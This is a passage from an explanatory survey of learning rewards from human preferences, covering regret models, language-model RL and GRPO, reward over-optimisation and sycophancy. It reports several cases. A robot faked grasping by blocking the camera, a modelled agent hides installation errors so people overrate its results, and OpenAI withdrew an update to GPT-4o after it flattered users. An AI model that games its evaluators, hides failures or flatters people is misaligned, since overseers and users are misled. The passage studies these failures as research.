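Regret has since become a standard alternative to summed reward, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats the two as the mainstream models of human preference. Regret has also changed how some researchers simulate human answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) doesn't use summed reward to simulate choices between short clips, because such choices don't match people's. Calculating regret took too much computation for its tasks, so the paper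 compares whole runs, for which the two models can agree.

### Why the 2017 formula can still work

The 2017 method trained a robot to do backflips, even though it fits the wrong quantity if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation. When people judge by regret, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the advantage under the best policy, which is 0 for the best actions in each state and negative for all others. An agent's total can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if the agent always takes a best action. The best policies are therefore the same at any discount factor. Using this advantage as a reward is equivalent to shaping the true reward with the ideal potential, V*, so the agent can choose the right action from the immediate reward alone.

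But the estimate is never exact, and its zero point is arbitrary, so loops with a positive total can reappear. A simpler approach is to skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the better approach was the one predicted from whether the agent could find a loop with a positive total and whether the task called for finishing.

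### When people look ahead and are wrong

Regret assumes the person knows the best behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving at the left edge will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so they prefer a clip of it heading left. An agent that knows the layout and assumes the person does too will conclude that the left edge is valuable in itself.

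Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its summed reward plus the person's estimate of the reward that will follow. Their method fits the reward and the estimate separately, so a mistaken belief affects only the estimate. They proved that the method recovers the right reward if people's choices meet certain conditions.

They also take Christiano and colleagues' observation that learned rewards were positive for behaviour that usually led to reward later as a sign that people look ahead. But the observation isn't evidence about people, because Christiano and colleagues offered it to explain a result with 1,400 simulated answers, and the program that gave those answers counted only the reward inside each clip.

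If people do look ahead, the learned reward can be high for a state that is only a means to an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how harmful this can be in a task with three states. Suppose the agent usually spends 100 steps in a waiting state with a reward of 0, then passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20 and returns to the waiting state. The average true reward is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. People value the stepping stone because it leads to the goal, so suppose its learned reward is +1. Under this learned reward, staying on the stepping stone forever earns 1 per step, while repeating the whole trip earns only 21/102, or about 0.21. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

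This is compatible with the result that mistaking advantage for reward is harmless, because the learned reward in the three-state example isn't an advantage. An advantage subtracts the value of the agent's current state, so staying on the stepping stone would score badly. The learned reward depends only on the state, so it can't include that subtraction.

*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between summed reward and regret. It assumes that people can foresee what the agent's current policy would lead to, but not that they know the best policy.

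### Changing the question instead of the formula

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the formula. The 2017 instructions already did this by telling contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, which amounts to asking for summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such guidance works, again using the delivery game.

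Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret moved their answers towards whichever measure they saw, in groups of about 40. Teaching people to calculate one of the two also moved their answers towards that measure, in groups of ten. Changing only the question had less effect. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant move towards regret. These groups had only nine people each, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

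People's answers may also have been closer to regret than to summed reward before any training. When the researchers taught people in the delivery game and then tested them in a new one, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted summed reward. This supports the 2022 finding, but the evidence comes from some of the same researchers and from simple grid games whose rewards all participants had learned beforehand.

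Training people to judge clips by summed reward did not always produce a better reward function. In the original delivery game, trained people followed the summed-reward model much more closely than untrained people did, yet the rewards fitted to their answers led to near-optimal driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed-reward comparisons leave out. When people ignore where a clip is heading, a reward function can't recover that information from their answers, however closely it fits them.

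## Does the framework still fit when the agent is a language model?

The agents so far have moved through mazes, games and rooms. A language model only writes text, but developers train it from people's comparisons of its answers, much as Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to do backflips.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each element of a Markov decision process has a counterpart in this process:

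| Element | In the corridor | In text generation |
|---|---|---|
| State | The robot's square | The prompt plus the tokens written so far |
| Action | Left or right | The next token |
| Transition | One square over, unless the wheels slip | The token joins the end of the text, with certainty |
| Reward | 1 or 5 at a prize | One score when the answer ends |
| γ | The designer's choice | Usually 1 |

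The policy is the language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) calls text generation an MDP\R, a Markov decision process with every element except the reward.

### One answer, token by token

The example starts with the prompt "The color of the sky". If the model adds "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". It then adds "blue", and an end marker finishes the run.

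Suppose the model begins with "is" 80% of the time and "tastes" otherwise. After "is", it writes "blue" 75% of the time and "green" otherwise, and then stops. The answer "is blue" earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. The model therefore earns 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.75, so the prompt has a value of 0.6. The values along the correct answer are:

| State | Next token | V of the state | Q of the token | Advantage |
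|---|---|---|---|---|
| The color of the sky | is | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| The color of the sky is | blue | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| The color of the sky is blue | end marker | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some earlier difficulties disappear in this setting. Every token makes the text longer, so the model can't return to an earlier state, and there are no positive circuits. The state records everything the model has written, so a reward can depend on the whole answer. A reward learned from comparisons has no fixed zero point, but this is harmless here because each answer gets exactly one score, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which answer is best.

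With the usual discount factor of γ = 1, the return stays finite because answers have a maximum length. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks use this value. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 would be worth 0.75 at the start if it arrived with the 30th token, but only 0.05 if it arrived with the 300th. A lower γ therefore favors short answers. Sun and van der Schaar point out that at γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300.

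### The whole answer as one action

A simpler description of the same task treats the complete answer as a single action. The model sees a prompt, produces an answer, and receives a score, which ends the run. Researchers call this a *contextual bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The prompt is the context, and each possible answer is an arm the model could pull. According to Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many methods for training language models from human feedback use this simplification.

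When the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, treating each token as an action gives the same training objective as treating the whole answer as one action. Han and Hu (2026) write out this equality in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the token rewards add up to the answer's score, so the expected total reward is the same either way.

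Both descriptions also give the same credit on average. As a single action, "is blue" has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is the sum of the three advantages in the table. "Is green" has an advantage of −0.6. An algorithm that gives every token the advantage of the whole answer will sometimes penalise "is", even though it was the right start. But three-quarters of the answers that start with "is" are correct, so the average credit for "is" is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which equals its own advantage.

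He, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that a score for the whole answer is enough to estimate the policy gradient without bias, even if each token has its own unknown reward. The score must equal the discounted sum of the token rewards. Rewards for intermediate steps therefore don't have to change the objective, but they can change the noise in the gradient estimate. When a long answer has one wrong step, whole-answer credit penalises hundreds of good tokens, and these errors average out only over many samples.

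### Where the two descriptions differ

One difference appears when the model that writes the answers isn't quite the same as the model being updated. This is common because developers use separate software for writing and training. An algorithm can correct for the mismatch by weighting each sample by how much more likely the updated model is to produce it. If every token in a 1,000-token answer is 1% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and that one answer can dominate the update. Correcting each token separately avoids such extreme weights, but Han and Hu show that this method follows the gradient of a different objective, which approximates the original only while the two models stay close.

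The difference is larger in conversations. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Sydney, which could mean the city in Australia or the one in Nova Scotia. Guessing Australia is right 70% of the time, while asking first leads to the right booking 95% of the time. If the run ends after one reply, asking earns 0 and guessing earns 0.7 on average. If the run includes the next turn, asking has a Q of 0.95 and is the better action. Treating the whole conversation as one action wouldn't work, because the model doesn't write the user's replies.

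Tools have the same effect. When a model searches the web or runs a program, it can't predict the result with certainty. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) therefore treats each complete response as one action in a partially observable MDP with many turns. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the state includes databases and files that the model can access only through its tools' output, so the text so far is not the full state, just as the camera picture wasn't in the corridor example.

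### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun describe a standard pipeline with three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on answers written by people, which teaches it to follow instructions. Good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct example, so in the second stage developers ask people to compare answers instead. In one example from the survey, a person compared two answers to the question "Who is the president of South Africa?" and preferred the one that named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that office-holders change over the one that just said "Jacob Zuma".

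The reward model is usually another copy of a pretrained language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit it to the comparisons. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the predicted score of its answers. The common choice has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. PPO also trains a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each unfinished answer.

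### The penalty for drifting

Developers don't usually maximise the predicted score alone. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the one from the first stage. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more. β sets the strength of the penalty. If training raises an answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the logarithm is ln 1.5, or 0.41, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's score by about 0.04.

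The reward model is only an estimate, and without the penalty the language model can drift towards unusual answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The penalty also restores some of the token-level structure. The logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so PPO can penalize drift at every token, even though the score arrives only at the end.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

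$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Two answers with equal scores therefore keep the same relative probability, which preserves some variety. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) works out the case where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The odds of a right answer then rise by a factor of e^(1/β):

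| Chance of a right answer before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to what it could already do. This describes the model that best satisfies the objective. A real training run may fall short of it, because training may never find an answer that the starting model writes once in a million attempts.

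The same formula makes it possible to skip the reward model. Solving it for r gives β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this to fit the language model to people's comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

DPO treats the whole answer as one action, but a token-level view can still improve it. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the difference in quality between a preferred and a rejected answer appears in the early tokens. Cutting both answers to the length of the shorter one before training raised a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 12.9% to 24.7%. The gains were smaller for models that already had more instruction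 training, and some of those models' unadjusted win rates fell.

### Reinforcement learning in name only?

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that the token-level MDP is degenerate when used to train reasoning models whose final answers are checked by a program. They object to the assumptions that the state is only the list of past actions and that every token gets an equal share of the final reward. Together, they argue, these assumptions turn the task into a contextual bandit, where the whole response is a single arm and generating tokens only assembles it.

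They focus on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each question and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

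The update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Samineni and colleagues point out that a much simpler method does almost the same thing. It samples answers from the current model, sorts them into right and wrong, and applies ordinary supervised training with a plus sign for right answers and a minus sign for wrong ones. On a set of school maths problems, this filtered fine-tuning scored 83.7% with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, against 82.4% for GRPO. With Qwen3-8B it scored 91.5%, against 92.1% for GRPO. The gap was larger on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, where a smaller model scored 65.9% with filtered fine-tuning and 71.4% with GRPO.

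They also blame equal credit for the growing length of reasoning models' answers, which others have taken as a sign of deeper thinking. GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token. An advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.0058 per token over 100 tokens, but −0.00058 over 1,000. In their Countdown runs, wrong answers grew much longer while right ones grew only slightly. However, a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by length without changing the MDP. The division may also not be the only cause. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide each answer by its own length, and the trained models still wrote longer answers.

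The resemblance to supervised training is also a weaker objection to the framework than it sounds. The fraction ∇π/π in COACH's update is the gradient of ln π, the direction supervised training follows to make a text more likely. Every policy-gradient method, including those for robots in ordinary MDPs, can therefore be described as weighted supervised training on the agent's own behaviour. Conversely, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on correct answers is a way to raise a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

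Chaudhry tested how much can be left out before the results get worse. He trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems whose answer is a single whole number. He trained one with GRPO. For the other, he sampled many answers from the starting model once, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on those.

| Training on the same 73 problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
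| Fine-tuning on correct answers, sampled once | 66.9% |
| The same, with three rounds of sampling | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

This doesn't contradict Samineni and colleagues, whose method kept sampling from the current model and also learned from wrong answers. Chaudhry's experiment covers one model and one kind of problem, and it doesn't separate the effects of fresh samples, wrong answers and other differences in training. But the experiment suggests that learning by trial and error does more than filter a fixed set of answers. GRPO leaves out the part of the framework that deals with sequences, since it never estimates whether an unfinished answer is going well.

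### What long tasks bring back

That omission does more harm when a task takes dozens of turns. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trained a critic and found that its value estimates stayed fairly stable within a turn but changed sharply between turns, which supports treating the turn as the unit of decision. *VETTA* (2026) estimates a value for the whole turn and one for each token in it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the language model review a finished run and uses its judgement to refine the Q value of each step. This raised success rates over GRPO by 7.7% in a simulated online shop and by 13.8% in simulated household tasks.

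Discounting has been less useful. *ProCredit* (2026) compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1, counting each turn as a step. Without discounting (γ = 1), task completion rates were about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points higher for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, respectively. At γ = 0.95, an early turn gets less credit because the run is long, even if the task needed that many turns.

Other researchers have gone back to the state. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles in which it made one move at a time. They compared a model that saw the starting board and its past moves with one that saw only the current board, and with one that saw every board and move so far:

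| What the model saw | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and past moves | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| All boards and moves | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The list of past moves is a valid Markov state, but different lists can lead to the same board, and the model has to learn separately that the same next move is right for all of them. Showing the model the board solves this, and removing the history helps further. The test exaggerates the problem for ordinary use because Yuan and Xie didn't let the models reason in writing, where they could have kept track of the board. The method also needs a task with a compact state that someone can identify, and a way to update that state after each move.

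A reward that comes only at the end also makes learning harder. If a task has 20 parts and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes all 20 about once in a million attempts, and every other attempt earns 0. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) instead reward each segment of an answer for reaching new intermediate results from a reference solution. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching all of them, so a model that finds a shortcut loses no reward. They prove that the best policies are the same as with the end reward alone, if some policy can reliably reach the answer.

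On synthetic maths problems with 16 steps, this raised the success rate from 8.4% to 41.5%. With 8 steps, it did slightly worse than the end reward (65.2% against 68.4%). After training on harder maths problems, the model did better than one trained with GRPO on the training problems but slightly worse on a 2025 competition (53.5% against 56.0%). Except on the simplest puzzles, Fu and colleagues also needed a second language model to judge which intermediate results an answer had reached, so the judge's mistakes become mistakes in the reward.

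## Does a learned reward avoid the faults of a written one?

Advocates of human feedback claim that a person's judgement supplies what a formula lacks. The backflip example supports them, because nobody had to define, measure or weight elegance. But the agent still maximises a function, and a strong optimiser will find where that function departs from the task objective, whether a programmer wrote it or a neural network learned it.

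A learned reward can depart from the task objective because the reward model mispredicts what a person would say, the person misjudges what they see, or different people want different things. Collecting more comparisons helps mainly with the model's mispredictions.

### When the reward model mispredicts the person

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The learned reward is 0.6 times the answer's true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. Suppose the feature is a confident tone, and only answer C has it:

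| Answer | Share of the starting model's answers | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C is the worst answer but has the highest reward. The starting model produces C so rarely that the reward model still correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting model.

As before, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β weights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β):

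| β | Share of answer C | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table. True quality rises at first because training replaces B with A, then falls because it replaces A with C. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when further training raises the learned reward but lowers true quality.

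A low average error on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The average covers the starting model's answers, and training changes which answers the model writes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this also changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. In the example, the undeserved 0.4 multiplies the odds of C by about 55 at β = 0.1 and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.02.

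Some errors in a learned reward are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer that training never makes likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors by their effect on training and finds that some help. Accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors usually predicted a trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did. Errors on common answers can do harm even when the optimiser is weak. In a five-answer example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a tightly limited search exploited such an error, and the true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

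### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the language model's gold score.

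They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Both ways, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

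Here a sets the early gains and b sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

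Random noise alone would not normally make the gold score fall. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. An answer whose learned reward is 2 above average then has an expected gold reward 1 above average, so optimising the learned reward still raises the gold reward, but by half as much. A falling gold score suggests systematic errors, like the bonus for a confident tone.

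Methods without a separate reward model also suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much it helps to train a reward model on more comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation reached. This favours the reward models, because a developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop optimising.

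The gain at the peak rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. With 500 times as many comparisons, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues explain this by treating training as a selection problem. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as M grows. They conclude that developers should let a model drift further only in proportion to ln M.

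The trend held when a third of the labels contradicted the gold model. For the smallest reward models, ln M fitted about as well as the square root of ln M, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers instead of reinforcement learning, and no people took part.

### Fresh feedback and cautious scores

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. Once C makes up a quarter of the answers, people will see it often and the reward model can learn that it is bad. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which learned to rally but not to win, was trained without these new comparisons.

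Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of new comparisons, each followed by a new reward model and more training. They used a small language model with 410 million parameters and a gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the language model had drifted far enough. In the fourth, it stayed positive even when the model drifted far. The most reliable method was to keep all earlier comparisons and restart each round from the original language model, because a model that had already over-optimised was hard to repair. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

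In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments, two tasks that have no answer key. A stronger Claude model played the expert, and a copy of the model being trained graded the answers. Training against this weak grader led to over-optimisation within a few hundred steps. For stories, it achieved at best 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores, and for research plans, 39%.

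Ye and Benton then retrained the grader at intervals on the expert's written assessments of the latest answers:

| Task | Share of the possible improvement | Expert assessments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Short stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

The expert's reasons mattered, since a story grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores became unreliable within 200 steps after every update. But Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert might be less consistent than a model.

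Another remedy is to estimate how uncertain the reward is by training several reward models and trusting a score only when they agree. Suppose three models each give A a reward of 0.54, but give C rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Ranking by the average still puts C first, at 0.57. Ranking by the lowest reward puts A first, just as planning for the worst case kept Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot out of the lava.

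The evidence that combining reward models helps is mixed. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds worked little better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, using either the average or the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling all the comparisons. But several reward models can agree and all be wrong if they learned from people who made the same mistake.

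### When the person misjudges what they see

In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, using people's comparisons of video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model could have predicted people's answers perfectly and still rewarded this trick. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

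*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of feedback from people who see only part of the situation. In this theory, a person forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the behaviour by its expected return under that belief. Standard training assumes that the person saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good the behaviour looks to that person, which can differ from its actual return.

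Their main example is an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can install it normally, install it with error messages hidden, or skip it. Suppose installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6 because nobody knows to fix it, and skipping 0. If the log is empty, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure, so they value an empty log at −3, the average of 0 and −6.

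| Policy | True average | Average as the person judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skip | 0 | −3 |

The agent learns to hide errors. If the person were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure, normal installation would look better. Lang and colleagues simulated this example with their own numbers, and the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

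They call this *deceptive inflation*, because the policy makes people overestimate its results. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices too much to show that it did well. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the person is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these problems, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse, when what the person sees depends only on the state.

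A developer could model the person's beliefs and correct for them. In four small simulations where the standard method failed, this correction produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors. Comparisons therefore can't reveal how the person values the two cases separately. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, and their program knew the simulated person's beliefs exactly, which no developer would.

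Giving the judges better information avoids having to guess their beliefs. OpenAI did this for the grasping robot by adding the white lines, but reported no measurements of the improvement. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing judgements based on partial information, which are easier to collect, with a few based on full information, or letting people question the agent about what happened. They didn't test either idea.

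### Does training on approval produce flattery?

A person who sees the whole answer can still prefer it for a bad reason, such as that it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree or flatter when it shouldn't.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

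Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. User approval was therefore part of both the reward and the check on it. This account comes from the company's early explanation of an update that changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

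Later studies looked for the preference in the data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with users in three collections of human comparisons:

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
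| Chatbot Arena (users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's facts were right. It also depended on the raters. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment participants slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

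A weak preference can have a large effect after optimisation. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 59% of the pairs that differed in agreement. If a reward model fitted this with a fixed bonus for agreement, the bonus under the Bradley–Terry formula would be ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. At β = 0.1, the best policy would then multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35, even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general condition: sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers.

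However, approval is not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, at stages from before any fine-tuning to release. Models gave weight to a user's wrong suggestion in the question even before any fine-tuning.

The tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects had a different origin. It began with fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the untuned models mostly kept their answers, while every fine-tuned model abandoned them more often. Preference training then reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. The main tests covered models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice questions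 without reasoning first, so current assistants may behave differently. Training on approval can increase sycophancy, but the effect depends on whose approval is used and on the rest of the training.

### When people want different things

Even if the people comparing answers are well informed and the reward model predicts each of them perfectly, they may disagree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, describes the standard assumption that every answer has one hidden score. Suppose three people rank a short, a detailed and a cautious answer to the same question:

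| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | detailed | cautious |
| 2 | detailed | cautious | short |
| 3 | cautious | short | detailed |

The short answer beats the detailed one, the detailed one beats the cautious one, and the cautious one beats the short one, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can match these votes. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair. More votes in the same proportions wouldn't change this, and the language model would learn nothing about which answer to give.

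A single score can also serve people badly even when their preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice. The formula gives blunt advice an extra reward of ln(60/40), or 0.41. If the starting model gives each kind half the time, then at β = 0.1 the best policy gives blunt advice 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer gentle advice almost never get it, even though the reward model predicts the split exactly. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

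Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest collecting comparisons from more representative groups. This makes the majority less arbitrary, but it can't remove a cycle or protect a minority. A more direct remedy is to learn a separate reward for each person, as Ji and Chen did before combining the results by vote. Each of the three people above has a consistent ranking, so three separate rewards would represent them. Separate rewards work for a chatbot, which can give each user a different answer, but they don't settle a shared decision, such as how much room a self-driving car should leave for cyclists.

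Adapting to each user can also make flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models a profile of the user just before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. This agreement also rose when the models saw an earlier conversation with a different person, so the models were not just learning what this user wanted.

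## Can better tools for writing and checking rewards replace the trainer?

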